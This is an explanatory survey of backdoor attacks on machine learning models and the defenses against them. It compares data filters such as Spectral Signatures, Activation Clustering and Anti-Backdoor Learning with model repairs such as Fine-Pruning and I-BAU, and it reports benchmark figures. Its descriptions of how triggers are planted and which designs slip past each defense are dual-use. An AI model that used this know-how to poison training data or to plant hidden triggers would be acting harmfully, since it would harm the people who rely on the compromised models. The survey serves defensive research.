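# Comparing backdoor defenses: filtering the training data versus repairing the trained model

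## Backdoors, poisoned data and the two places to defend

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a machine learning model during training. The model works normally until an input contains a particular signal, called the trigger, and then produces the output the attacker chose. Attackers usually plant backdoors by tampering with the training data. The two main defenses are filtering the data and repairing the model. Data filtering means finding the tampered examples and removing them from the training set. Model repair means changing a trained model's weights (the numbers a network learns) or its structure so that the trigger stops working. Researchers have tested both mostly on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, and more recently on large language models.

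### A yellow square on a stop sign

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a backdoor in a network that finds traffic signs in photographs and classifies them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. The researchers added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to stop signs in training photographs, changed the labels to "speed limit", and trained the network on a dataset that included the altered photographs. The resulting model classified 90.3 percent of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary photographs was 89.3 percent, compared with 90.0 percent for a model trained only on unaltered photographs. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

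This example illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. The yellow square is the trigger, and each doctored photograph is a poisoned sample. The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned samples divided by the size of the training set. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that produce the attacker's output, here 90.3 percent. Testers normally exclude images that already belong to the attacker's target class, since classifying a speed-limit sign as a speed-limit sign isn't evidence of a backdoor. Clean accuracy is accuracy on test inputs without a trigger, here 89.3 percent.

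Average accuracy can hide a drop on one class, though. In the yellow-square model, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 to 82.9 percent, while accuracy on warning signs rose.

In a simpler experiment, Gu and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits to misread digits when the image had one bright pixel in the bottom right corner. They built 90 versions, one for each pair of true and false digits. On clean images, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without the backdoor, and in some versions it was slightly lower. At least 99.9 percent of the images with the bright pixel were classified as the attacker wanted. A buyer who checks such a model against a held-out set of clean images will accept it.

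### Dirty labels and clean labels

The stop-sign attack is a dirty-label attack, meaning that the label doesn't match what the picture shows. This mismatch makes the poison easy to plant and, in principle, easy to spot. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) starts from this weakness, noting that anyone who inspected the poisoned images would notice the blatantly wrong labels. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) point out in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* that a trainer could even automate the check by running an existing classifier over the data and looking for disagreements with the labels.

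In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. This makes the backdoor harder to implant than with false labels, where only the trigger explains the label. A network can recognize an ordinary picture of a bird without the trigger, so it can fit the label without learning that a faint pattern in the corner also means "bird".

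How much data a clean-label attack must poison depends on its design. In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested a crude version on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They added an arbitrary trigger to target-class images and changed nothing else. This worked only at extreme rates, such as 70 percent of the target class. Barni and colleagues, working with handwritten digits, found that success dropped quickly once they poisoned less than 20 percent of the target class. Label-consistent attacks improve on this by first making the original content of the poisoned images harder to recognize, so that the network relies more on the trigger. Zeng and colleagues instead optimized the trigger to point toward the target class, so that the network learns it almost as readily as a natural feature. By poisoning 0.05 percent of the Tiny-ImageNet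 dataset, they reached an ASR of 85.81 percent, compared with 1.72 percent for earlier clean-label attacks at the same rate.

Papers on clean-label attacks often report the percentage of one class that is poisoned, rather than the percentage of the whole training set. If there are ten classes of equal size, poisoning 20 percent of one class affects 2 percent of the training set. If there are a hundred, poisoning every image in the target class affects only 1 percent.

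### Five attacks that recur in the tests

Most of the evidence on defenses comes from a short list of attacks:

- BadNets puts a small visible patch on the image, such as the yellow square or a few bright pixels in a corner.
- Blended, from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, lays a second picture faintly over the whole image; they used a Hello Kitty cartoon and a field of random noise.
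- SIG, the usual name for the attack by Barni and colleagues, adds faint wave-like stripes across the image and keeps the labels clean.
- WaNet, from Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, bends the whole image very slightly and smoothly, with no added content.
- Narcissus adds the optimized pattern described above, which looks like noise, and keeps the labels clean.

The differences matter because a defense usually assumes something about what a trigger looks like. Nguyen and Tran designed the WaNet attack to violate the assumption that triggers are patches. In their test, its images fooled human inspectors 28 percent of the time, compared with less than 8 percent for each of four older attacks.

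WaNet also differs from the other attacks because Nguyen and Tran designed it for an attacker who runs the whole training process and delivers a finished model. The customer never receives a poisoned dataset to filter. The attacker needs control of training because, when Nguyen and Tran simply mixed warped images with false labels into the data, the network learned small pixel-level traces of the warping, and an existing detector could find the backdoor. They therefore added images that were warped at random but correctly labeled, to force the network to respond only to the one chosen warp. Benchmarks still test filters against WaNet, which is useful for comparison but doesn't match the threat Nguyen and Tran had in mind.

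### Where a defender can act

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large public benchmark of attacks and defenses, groups defenses into four stages by when they act. *TimeGuard* (2026), a paper on forecasting models, uses the same stages. The defender is assumed to have access to different things at each stage.

| Where the defense acts | What the defender needs | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
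| Before training (data filtering) | The suspect dataset, and compute to train a model on what remains | A smaller dataset |
| During training (in-training defense) | The suspect dataset and control of the training procedure | A trained model |
| After training (model repair) | The model's weights, and often some trusted clean data | An altered model |
| At inference | A running model and the inputs that reach it | A decision on each input, or a corrected prediction |

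An in-training defense changes the training procedure rather than the poisoned dataset, for example by reducing the influence of suspicious samples. An inference defense leaves the backdoor in the model and screens incoming inputs for triggers.

The stages overlap in practice. "Before training" is a slightly misleading name for filtering, since many filters look for poison in a network's internal activations, gradients or training loss. The defender usually has to train that network on the suspect data, and may then need a second training run to produce a model worth deploying. Wu and colleagues list one method, Anti-Backdoor Learning, as both a way to detect poisoned samples and an in-training defense.

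Trusted clean data, a small set that the defender knows to be free of poison, also matters across the stages. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, assume that every defender has some, to measure clean accuracy and to use as a reference for spotting anomalies. They are less comfortable with defenses that require clean samples from the model's own training set, because someone who takes a model from a public repository will rarely have those. New data of the same general kind is a more realistic requirement.

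### A dataset on one side, a model on the other

Evaluators can score a data filter directly by its true positive rate (TPR), the share of poisoned samples it flagged, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of clean samples it flagged by mistake. They can't directly measure its attack success rate (ASR), because a filter outputs a dataset rather than a model. They can measure a repaired model's ASR and clean accuracy immediately, but they can't calculate TPR or FPR because there are no flagged samples to count.

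There is also no simple way to convert one kind of score into the other. Suppose a training set has 50,000 images and a poisoning rate of 5 percent. A filter with a TPR of 99 percent removes 2,475 of the 2,500 poisoned images. The remaining 25 are about 0.05 percent of the data, the same share that Zeng and colleagues used to plant their backdoor. With a cruder clean-label trigger, 25 images would probably have no effect. Chen and colleagues needed only 115 poisoned images, in a training set of around 600,000 faces, to push the ASR of their Blended attack above 80 percent. So a filter with a high TPR may or may not prevent the backdoor, depending on the trigger. The effect of false positives is just as hard to predict, because an FPR of 5 percent could do the model no harm or could remove the rare examples it most needed.

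The obvious way to compare filtering with model repair is filter-and-retrain, which means training a new model on the filtered data and measuring that model. This puts both families of defense on the same scale, but it requires a training run for every combination of filter and attack. The result then depends on how the evaluator trained the new model as well as on how well the filter worked.

The two defenses also face different attackers. In its taxonomy of attacks, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes control of the training data from control of the model. Filtering defends against someone who can slip samples into a dataset. Repair often has the harder job of defending against someone who trained the model, and who could shape the training procedure or, as Gu and colleagues allow, set the weights by hand.

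### Who can use which

Many people download models from public repositories and generally have no access to the training data, so they can't filter it. Nguyen and Tran set aside training-stage defenses for this reason. *When the World Lies* (2026) studies a version of this case with world models, which predict how an environment will respond to actions. The victim has a downloaded checkpoint and some clean data, but has never seen a triggered example. The victim can still repair the model, but has to do it without knowing what the trigger looks like.

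In the opposite case, a customer sends data to a closed training service and can only query the resulting model. Abad and colleagues note that this customer cannot inspect the model and has to use it as it is. The customer can still filter the data before uploading it, but cannot repair the weights.

Gu and colleagues describe a mixed case, in which a user hands training to an outside company and receives the weights. If the company is dishonest, filtering the data first would not help, because the company can add its own poison afterwards. But the user has the weights and a clean validation set, which is about what a typical repair requires. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), a paper on language models, draws the basic division between the defender as model trainer, who controls the data and the training, and the defender as model recipient, who has only the finished parameters.

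Only organizations that collect data from sources they do not fully trust and train on it themselves can choose between the two families of defense. They can filter the data and retrain, or repair the model they already have. A direct comparison helps them decide, but it mostly shows everyone else how much they lose by being unable to use the other option.

### Deciding whether a model has a backdoor

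Backdoor detection, a third task that is easy to confuse with filtering and repair, aims to determine whether a given model contains a backdoor. A filter classifies individual training samples instead of the model. Repair need not produce any verdict, and a cautious defender can apply it to a model that may be clean.

The largest effort on detection was TrojAI, a program of the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA. In the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain that it concentrated on finished models because many organizations get theirs from vendors or open repositories and can see little or none of the training data. Its teams settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model. It is fast, and it works best on smaller models when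 the defender has reference models for comparison. Trigger inversion reconstructs a trigger from the model's behavior. It takes much more computation but was arguably more successful in the program's competitions.

A detector may find something that behaves like a backdoor in a model that nobody attacked. Models sometimes learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit these much like a planted trigger.

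The owner of a model flagged as backdoored still has to discard, retrain or repair it. TrojAI began with detection alone and added removal in a second phase from 2022. Reese and colleagues report that the removal methods they tried can reduce the threat, but that complete removal without harm to normal performance remains unsolved, and a defender cannot be certain that a repaired model is clean.

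## How data filters and model repairs work

Every backdoor defense depends on some difference between what a network learns from poisoned samples and what it learns from ordinary ones. Some methods look for that difference in the features the network computes for each training image, and others look for it in the neurons that stay inactive on clean data. An attack that doesn't produce the expected difference should get past the defense, so knowing how a method works gives a fair idea of which attacks will defeat it.

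### Spectral Signatures

In its later layers, an image classifier turns each picture into a list of numbers, called a representation, and the last layer picks a class from those numbers. Training strengthens whatever in the representation helps to predict the label. When the poisoned images carry false labels, the trigger is the best predictor available, so the network comes to register it strongly. The poisoned images then end up some distance from the clean images that share their label. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, built a filter on this:

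1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Take all the training images with one label and compute their representations.
3. Subtract the average representation of the class from each.
4. Find the top singular vector, which is the direction along which these centered representations vary most.
5. Score each image by its squared projection onto that direction, and remove the images with the highest scores.
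6. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on what is left.

The defender has to supply an upper bound on the number of poisoned images, and the filter removes 1.5 times that number from each class.

Suppose a class has ten images, two of them poisoned, and the model represents each image with only two numbers. The clean images lie near (0, 0), and the trigger moves the poisoned ones to (10, 0). The class average is about (2, 0).

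| Images | Representation | After centering | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 poisoned | (10, 0) | (8, 0) | 64 |
| 1 clean | (−2, 0) | (−4, 0) | 16 |
| 1 clean | (0, 0) | (−2, 0) | 4 |
| 4 clean | (0, 1) or (0, −1) | (−2, 1) or (−2, −1) | 4 |
| 2 clean | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 1 |

The squares of the first centered number sum to 166 and those of the second to 4, so the top singular vector is the first axis. With an upper bound of two poisoned images, the filter removes the three highest-scoring images, which are the two poisoned ones and one clean one.

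If the class is more varied, with the four images at (0, 1) and (0, −1) moved out to (0, 10) and (0, −10), the squares along the second axis add up to 400. The top singular vector switches to that axis, so the poisoned images score zero. The filter then removes three clean images and keeps all the poisoned ones.

Tran and colleagues prove a condition under which this cannot happen. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of both the clean group and the poisoned group in any direction. The method separates the two groups almost completely if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε. To meet this condition, the averages must be about 11σ apart at a poisoned share of 5 percent and about 35σ apart at 0.5 percent. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not try to tighten the constant, but the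 distance it requires clearly grows as the poisoned share shrinks.

When Tran and colleagues added mislabeled cars to the cat class in CIFAR-10, the top singular value of the class's representations rose from 1,017 to 1,884. The filter missed more poisoned images when the network had learned the backdoor poorly. With 250 poisoned images in the bird class, the ASR was 74 percent and the filter missed 57 of the images. With 500, the ASR was 90 percent and the filter missed 7. The missed images did little harm in either case, since the ASR after retraining was 2 percent or less.

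The filter also discards a good deal of clean data by design. With an upper bound of 250, it removes 375 images from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, or 3,750 in all. At most 250 of those are poisoned, so the filter also removes about 7 percent of the clean data. The method is still in use, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the same steps to models that process source code.

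### Activation Clustering

Activation Clustering looks for two groups rather than one unusual direction. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) observe in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that a stop sign with a yellow square and a real speed-limit sign get the same label for different reasons. The first activates the network's features for stop signs and for the trigger, while the second activates its features for speed-limit signs. The network had to learn to tell stop signs from speed-limit signs, but not one kind of speed-limit sign from another, so the gap between poisoned and clean images should be larger than the natural gaps within a class.

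The defender trains a network on the suspect data, records the activations of the last hidden layer, and sorts them by class. A standard technique, independent component analysis, compresses each list of activations to ten numbers. The k-means algorithm then divides each class into two clusters by distance. It returns two clusters for a clean class too, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out, so the defender needs some way to decide whether either of them is poison. Chen and colleagues offer three:

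- **Relative size.** Clean classes split somewhere between 50/50 and 70/30. Classes with 15 percent poison split 85/15.
- **Silhouette score.** This measures how well two clusters fit the data. Poisoned classes mostly scored 0.13 or more and clean ones never above 0.11, but two poisoned classes scored only 0.09 and 0.10.
- **Exclusionary reclassification.** The defender trains a new model without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify that cluster. Clean images mostly get their own label back, whereas poisoned stop signs come back as stop signs. This was the most reliable test, at the price of another training run.

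Activation Clustering needs no trusted clean data and, with the third test, no estimate of how much poison there is. But it assumes that poisoned images are mislabeled. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned birds are birds, so they have no features from another class to set them apart. Exclusionary reclassification has the same problem, since a new model would probably classify them as birds and the cluster would pass as clean. Small amounts of poison should also be hard to detect, because a few dozen images among 5,000 barely affect where k-means draws its boundary. Chen and colleagues tested classes with 10 to 33 percent poison.

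The shape of the trigger seems to affect how well both filters work. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks* notes that poisoned and clean features separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, as in a single-pixel attack on CIFAR-10. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) used both filters to pick out the most suspicious 1 percent of a training set. The filters detected BadNets samples well but did poorly on four other attacks, including Blended and SIG. Li and colleagues think that triggers covering the whole image produce confusing representations, with no clear second group.

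### Meta-Sift

Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering try to detect poisoned samples, and any they miss stay in the training set. Meta-Sift (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022), from much the same team as Narcissus, instead tries to find images that are almost certainly clean. It uses the fact that a model trained only on clean data will have a high loss on poisoned samples. Loss measures how far a prediction is from the label, and training tries to reduce it.

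The method searches for a way to divide the dataset into a training part B and a remainder, so that a model trained on B has the highest possible loss on the remainder:

choose B to maximize Σ L(θ(B), z), summed over every sample z outside B

Here L is the loss and θ(B) is the weights that minimize the loss on B. B must contain the same number of samples from each class and at least half of the data. The second condition reflects the assumption that poisoned samples are a minority. Without it, the search could just as well produce a model trained on the poison and tested on the clean data.

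There are too many possible divisions to try, so Meta-Sift gives each sample a weight between 0 and 1. A small second network of about 100 nodes sets the weight from the sample's loss. After one pass of ordinary training, the two networks update in turn over a single pass through the data. The defender repeats this with several random seeds, applies each trained pair of networks to randomly cropped, rotated and blurred copies of the images, and averages the weights. The images with the highest averages in each class form the clean set.

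Zeng and colleagues say the method can reliably select about 5 percent of a dataset, which is too little to train a good model on. Its main use is to provide trusted clean data for other defenses, including the repairs described below. Even a few poisoned images in that data can greatly weaken a repair. On a dataset of German traffic signs, the repair method I-BAU reduced the ASR of BadNets from 97 to 13 percent using 1,000 clean images. When eight of the 1,000 were poisoned, the ASR was still 82 percent after the repair.

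Picking out clean images by eye is unreliable. Zeng and colleagues hired 48 annotators from three data-labeling companies to inspect small CIFAR-10 datasets in which a tenth of the images were poisoned. The annotators missed about 11 percent of the poisoned images that had both a trigger and a false label. They missed more than 86 percent of those that had been altered but correctly labeled, while random guessing would have missed about 90 percent.

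Clean-label attacks should be the hardest case for Meta-Sift as well, because a correctly labeled image with a faint trigger may not have a high loss. On the traffic signs, the method separated BadNets samples from clean ones almost perfectly, but against Narcissus its precision stayed high only for the first 2,000 or so images selected, about 5 percent of the dataset.

### Anti-Backdoor Learning

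Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), the in-training defense that also works as a filter, relies on how quickly a network learns a backdoor. Li and colleagues poisoned 10 percent of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn and tracked the loss. For six of them, the average loss on poisoned images was close to zero after two epochs (passes through the training data), while the loss on clean images fell gradually. An attacker can't easily avoid this, since a trigger that is hard to learn needs more poisoned samples to work.

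The gap doesn't last. After about 20 epochs many clean images have a low loss too, so ABL changes the early training to keep the two groups apart. For each image with loss ℓ, it minimizes

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ, with γ = 0.5

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) trains normally on an image while its loss is above 0.5. If the loss falls below 0.5, ABL flips its sign, so the next update pushes the loss back up. This keeps the loss on clean images near 0.5, but the loss on poisoned images falls so fast that it drops below the threshold anyway. After 20 epochs, ABL isolates the 1 percent of images with the lowest loss. In a test with BadNets, every isolated image was poisoned, compared with 26 percent without the changed loss.

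In the implementation by Li and colleagues, the model next trains normally on the full dataset for 60 epochs to recover clean accuracy. By this point it has the backdoor. In the last 20 epochs, ABL minimizes the loss on the other images *minus* the loss on the isolated ones. Subtracting that loss moves the model away from giving the isolated images their labels, which breaks the link between the trigger and the target class.

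One experiment shows why unlearning can succeed where filtering fails. Ten percent of the training data was poisoned, and the defense isolated 1 percent of the dataset, leaving 9 percent still poisoned. A new model trained without the isolated images had an ASR of 100 percent, while unlearning with the same images reduced the ASR to 3 percent. Removing 500 of the 5,000 poisoned images left enough to implant the backdoor, but 500 examples with the same trigger and label were enough to identify the association and undo it.

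ABL needs no trusted clean data. It should be weakest against a backdoor that the network learns slowly, or one that sends different images to different classes, which leaves no single link between trigger and class to break. Li and colleagues add that Blended and SIG may be harder to isolate because their triggers mix with the background. Their results support this for Blended, whose ASR remained between 16 and 25 percent on three datasets, but not for SIG, whose ASR ended at about 5 percent or less even though it was one of the more slowly learned attacks.

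If the dataset is clean, ABL unlearns 1 percent of perfectly good images. On CIFAR-10 this cost less than one percentage point of accuracy.

### Fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning

The repairs below all use a small amount of trusted clean data. The simplest is fine-tuning, which trains the model a little longer on that data in the hope that the model will lose whatever the data doesn't reinforce.

Clean data doesn't penalize the backdoor. In most image classifiers, a neuron outputs zero unless its total input is positive. If a neuron outputs zero on every clean image, changing its weights slightly doesn't affect the loss, so the loss gives fine-tuning no signal to change them. Without the gradual weight shrinkage that some training procedures apply, a backdoor that depends on such neurons can survive any amount of ordinary fine-tuning. *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) notes that neither standard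 fine-tuning nor pruning reliably removes a backdoor completely.

*BadNets* found that triggers activate neurons that clean images leave dormant. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) describes a defense that targets these neurons. The defender runs clean images through the model, records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active. Pruning stops when accuracy on the clean images falls below a chosen limit.

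Liu and colleagues observed three phases of pruning. The first neurons removed respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so removing them has no effect. The next respond only to the trigger, and removing them makes the ASR collapse. After that, pruning removes neurons the model needs, and clean accuracy drops. The defender sees only the clean accuracy, so they don't know when the second phase has ended. In tests on face, speech and traffic-sign recognition, the ASR fell sharply only after 68 to 82 percent of the neurons in the layer had been pruned. Stopping once clean accuracy had fallen by about 4 percent reduced the ASR from 99 to 0 percent for faces, but only from 98 to 35 percent for traffic signs.

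An attacker who controls training can defeat pruning by making the backdoor use the same neurons as the normal task. Liu and colleagues built such an attack and countered it by fine-tuning the model after pruning it. Fine-tuning complements pruning because it can change the neurons that clean images activate. In some cases the combination reduced the ASR to 0 percent and lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. The combination is still likely to work poorly when the backdoor and the normal task share neurons so closely that brief fine-tuning leaves both in place.

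### Neural Attention Distillation

Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) gives fine-tuning a more specific goal. It builds on knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. The defender first fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model on clean data, and this copy becomes the teacher. The original model is the student. It trains on the same clean data to do two things at once: predict the correct labels and match the teacher's attention maps. An attention map combines the activations of a layer into a single picture of how strongly each region of the image activates it. In outline, the student minimizes

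classification loss + β · (distance between the student's and the teacher's attention maps)

and β sets how much the imitation counts.

NAD assumes that the backdoor shows up as misplaced attention, and that even imperfect fine-tuning has corrected some of it in the teacher. It also assumes that the student's new attention, learned only from clean images, will carry over to images with a trigger. If fine-tuning barely affected the backdoor, the teacher will pass it on to the student. A trigger spread over the whole image should also be difficult, since there is no single region for the model to stop attending to. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, give another reason for the ASR that remains after NAD. The method compares only attention maps of the same order and ignores the relations between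 maps of different orders.

### Adversarial Neuron Pruning

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), from *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021), removes neurons as Fine-Pruning does, but it chooses those most sensitive to small changes in their weights and biases. When these changes are chosen to increase the model's error as much as possible, a backdoored model fails more easily than a clean one. It also tends to predict the attacker's target class even for images with no trigger, because the changes activate the backdoor.

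ANP uses this to find the neurons responsible. It gives every neuron a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. It then adjusts the masks on clean data so that the model classifies well both without nudges and under the most damaging ones. Neurons that make the model fragile end up with low masks, and the defender prunes those below a threshold.

A neuron can be active on clean images and still be sensitive, so ANP can catch some backdoor neurons that Fine-Pruning would leave in place. It works best if a fairly small group of neurons produces the backdoor behavior. When the backdoor is spread over many neurons, none of them stands out. Removing sensitive neurons also lowers clean accuracy if they contribute heavily to classifying clean images.

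### I-BAU

The methods so far never try to reconstruct the trigger. I-BAU does, repeatedly, and trains the model to ignore what it finds. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, treat backdoor removal as a minimax problem, in which one side tries to make a quantity as large as possible and the other tries to make it as small as possible:

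min over θ [ max over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ C, of (1/n) Σᵢ L( f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ ) ]

The xᵢ are n trusted clean images, and the yᵢ are their correct labels. The model f has weights θ and loss L. The inner part searches for one pattern δ, no larger than C, that raises the average loss as much as possible when added to all the images. In a backdoored model, something resembling the trigger should be unusually effective at this. The outer part then changes the weights so that the model gives the correct labels even with that pattern present. The formula doesn't include a target class, so the defender doesn't need to know which class the attacker chose or whether there are several.

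In I-BAU, finding the most damaging pattern and updating the weights depend on each other, because a different pattern may be the most damaging once the weights change. According to Zeng and colleagues, earlier methods split the problem into separate steps. Neural Cleanse, for example, reconstructs a trigger and then fine-tunes the model against it. I-BAU's weight update includes an extra term for how the most damaging pattern would shift in response to the update. This is the "implicit hypergradient" of the paper's title.

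I-BAU assumes that a single added pattern, with size at most C, can imitate the trigger. This assumption works well for a patch, and perhaps for a faint overlay, but poorly for WaNet, which bends the image. Bending changes pixels differently depending on the image's content, so no single pattern reproduces the effect on every image. A strong trigger may also exceed C.

The sensitivity to poisoned images in supposedly clean data in the Meta-Sift experiments has a similar explanation. I-BAU adds its pattern to relatively few of the clean images, and Zeng and colleagues argue that a few poisoned images easily outweigh the resulting forgetting because they keep reinforcing the backdoor.

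### Predicted weak points

The table lists what each method needs, what it assumes, and where it should fail given how it works. Experiments can test these predictions.

| Method | What the defender needs | Assumption about the backdoor | Predicted weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | Suspect data, a network trained on it, an upper bound on the poison | Poisoned images shift a class strongly in one direction | Few poisoned samples, clean labels, very varied classes |
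| Activation Clustering | Suspect data and a network trained on it | Poisoned and clean images of a class form two groups | Clean labels, few poisoned samples, whole-image triggers |
| Meta-Sift | Suspect data with poison in the minority | A model trained on clean data has a high loss on poison | Clean-label triggers that resemble natural features; larger selections |
| ABL | Suspect data and control of training | The network learns poison first, and it all points to one class | Slowly learned triggers, several target classes |
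| Fine-tuning | Weights and trusted clean data | The model loses what clean data doesn't reinforce | Backdoors in neurons that clean images never activate |
| Fine-Pruning | Weights and trusted clean data | Backdoor neurons are dormant on clean images | Backdoors that share neurons with the normal task |
| NAD | Weights and trusted clean data | Fine-tuning corrects the teacher's attention at least partly | A teacher that keeps the backdoor; whole-image triggers |
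| ANP | Weights and trusted clean data | A small group of unusually sensitive neurons carries the backdoor | Backdoors spread over many neurons |
| I-BAU | Weights and very pure clean data | One small added pattern can imitate the trigger | Warping and other triggers that differ from image to image; slightly poisoned "clean" data |

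## Scoring a filtered dataset and a repaired model on the same scale

Spectral Signatures produces a list of images to delete, and I-BAU produces a new set of weights. To compare them, an evaluator has to train a model on the images that remain after deletion, then decide what to measure in both models. Choices at either step can change which defense looks better.

### How well a filter separates poisoned from clean samples

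Suppose an attacker has poisoned 500 of the 50,000 images in a training set, a poisoning rate of 1 percent. A filter with a TPR of 95 percent and an FPR of 5 percent sorts them like this:

| | Flagged | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Clean | 2,475 | 47,025 | 49,500 |
| Total | 2,950 | 47,050 | 50,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned. Here it is 475 out of 2,950, or about 16 percent, so roughly five of every six images the filter deletes are clean. Precision is low because clean images outnumber poisoned ones 99 to 1, so even the small fraction of clean images that the filter flags outnumbers the poisoned images it catches. With the same TPR and FPR, precision would be 68 percent at a poisoning rate of 10 percent and about 2 percent at a rate of 0.1 percent.

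Detection accuracy, the share of all images that the filter classifies correctly, is 95 percent in this example. A filter that flags nothing would score 99 percent but leave all 500 poisoned images in place, so detection accuracy does not measure whether a filter works.

Low precision doesn't always matter much. The 2,475 clean images are only 5 percent of the clean data, and a large dataset can often spare that much.

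Most filters give each sample a suspicion score and flag everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both TPR and FPR. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes a filter's performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned sample has a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Perfect separation gives 1, and random scores give 0.5.

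AUROC also includes performance at thresholds that no defender would use. For example, two filters could both have an AUROC of 0.95. Filter A ranks 90 percent of the poisoned samples above every clean one and scatters the rest at random among the clean samples. Filter B ranks all the poisoned samples just below the top 5 percent of the clean ones. If a defender can lose only 1 percent of the clean data, filter A will catch about 90 percent of the poisoned samples and filter B will catch none.

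A TPR at a stated FPR avoids this problem. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), on poisoned training data for language models, reports both AUROC and the TPR at an FPR of at most 5 percent. It tests a filter that flags the examples with the highest loss after two epochs of training on poisoned data. The filter's AUROC was 0.029 on one task and 0.000 on two others. The losses separated poisoned from clean examples almost perfectly, but in the wrong direction, because the poisoned examples had the lowest losses. ABL flags examples with low losses for this reason.

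The same experiment used equal numbers of poisoned and clean samples. That doesn't bias TPR, FPR or AUROC, but it hides the effect of the base rate on precision. The filter in the table above would have a precision of 95 percent on a balanced sample, instead of 16 percent.

### Training a model on what the filter leaves

A filter-and-retrain comparison has four steps:

1. Build one poisoned training set and train the undefended model on it.
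2. Give the dataset to each filter and the undefended model to each repair method.
3. Train a new model from scratch on each filtered dataset.
4. Measure ASR and clean accuracy for every resulting model, using the same test images.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, retrained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on filtered data. They tested eight filters on 22 versions of two datasets, including two clean versions, and ran each test three times, which produced 528 retrained models.

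In experiments by Qi and colleagues, a filter's true positive rate (TPR) poorly predicted the attack success rate (ASR) after retraining. They call a filter successful if its TPR is above 80 percent, and a defense successful if it brings the ASR below 20 percent. On German traffic signs, Activation Clustering found 95.6 percent of the poisoned images in the Blended attack, but the retrained model still had an ASR of 71.8 percent, compared with 98.2 percent with no defense. Against WaNet on the same dataset, Spectral Signatures found only 54 percent of the poisoned images, yet the ASR fell from 70 to 7.1 percent. The filter also removed half of the clean images, and the retrained model's clean accuracy was 93.5 percent, compared with 97 percent for a model trained on the full, unpoisoned dataset.

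Retraining on the filtered data can leave the attack slightly stronger. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for datasets that combine images and text. After filtering, attack success was at most 10 percent in 17 of 19 configurations. In one of the other two, it rose from 93.1 to 94 percent, although the filter had found most of the poison. In one of the 17, attack success was 6.8 percent after filtering, but it had been only 4.4 percent before. Without the undefended model's result, an evaluator would wrongly credit the filter with stopping an attack that was already failing without it.

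The scale also needs a realistic lower end, because a model without a backdoor can still have an ASR well above zero. An oracle filter, an experimental control that uses the true poison labels to remove every poisoned sample and nothing else, shows where that lower end lies. Cui, Yuan and colleagues included one in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (2022), in tests where a language model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. With the oracle filter, the ASR was still 12.3 percent for an attack that inserts odd words and 32.5 percent for one that rewrites the sentence's syntax. Those models had learned no backdoor, but they misclassified some of the altered reviews, and with only two possible labels, every mistake on a triggered review counts as a success for the attacker. Cui and colleagues' own filter, CUBE, reduced the ASR of the inserted-word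 attack to 15.9 percent, close to the 12.3 percent achieved by perfect filtering.

### What to hold fixed

Two papers can test the same filter against the same attack and get very different models. Qi and colleagues used Activation Clustering against BadNets on CIFAR-10 and got a model with a clean accuracy of 91.7 percent and an ASR of 0.8 percent. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) reports a clean accuracy of 48.8 percent and an ASR of 16.6 percent. That paper used a poisoning rate of 10 percent, while Qi and colleagues tried to pick the lowest rate at which each attack still worked. The architectures also differed slightly, and the implementations may have too.

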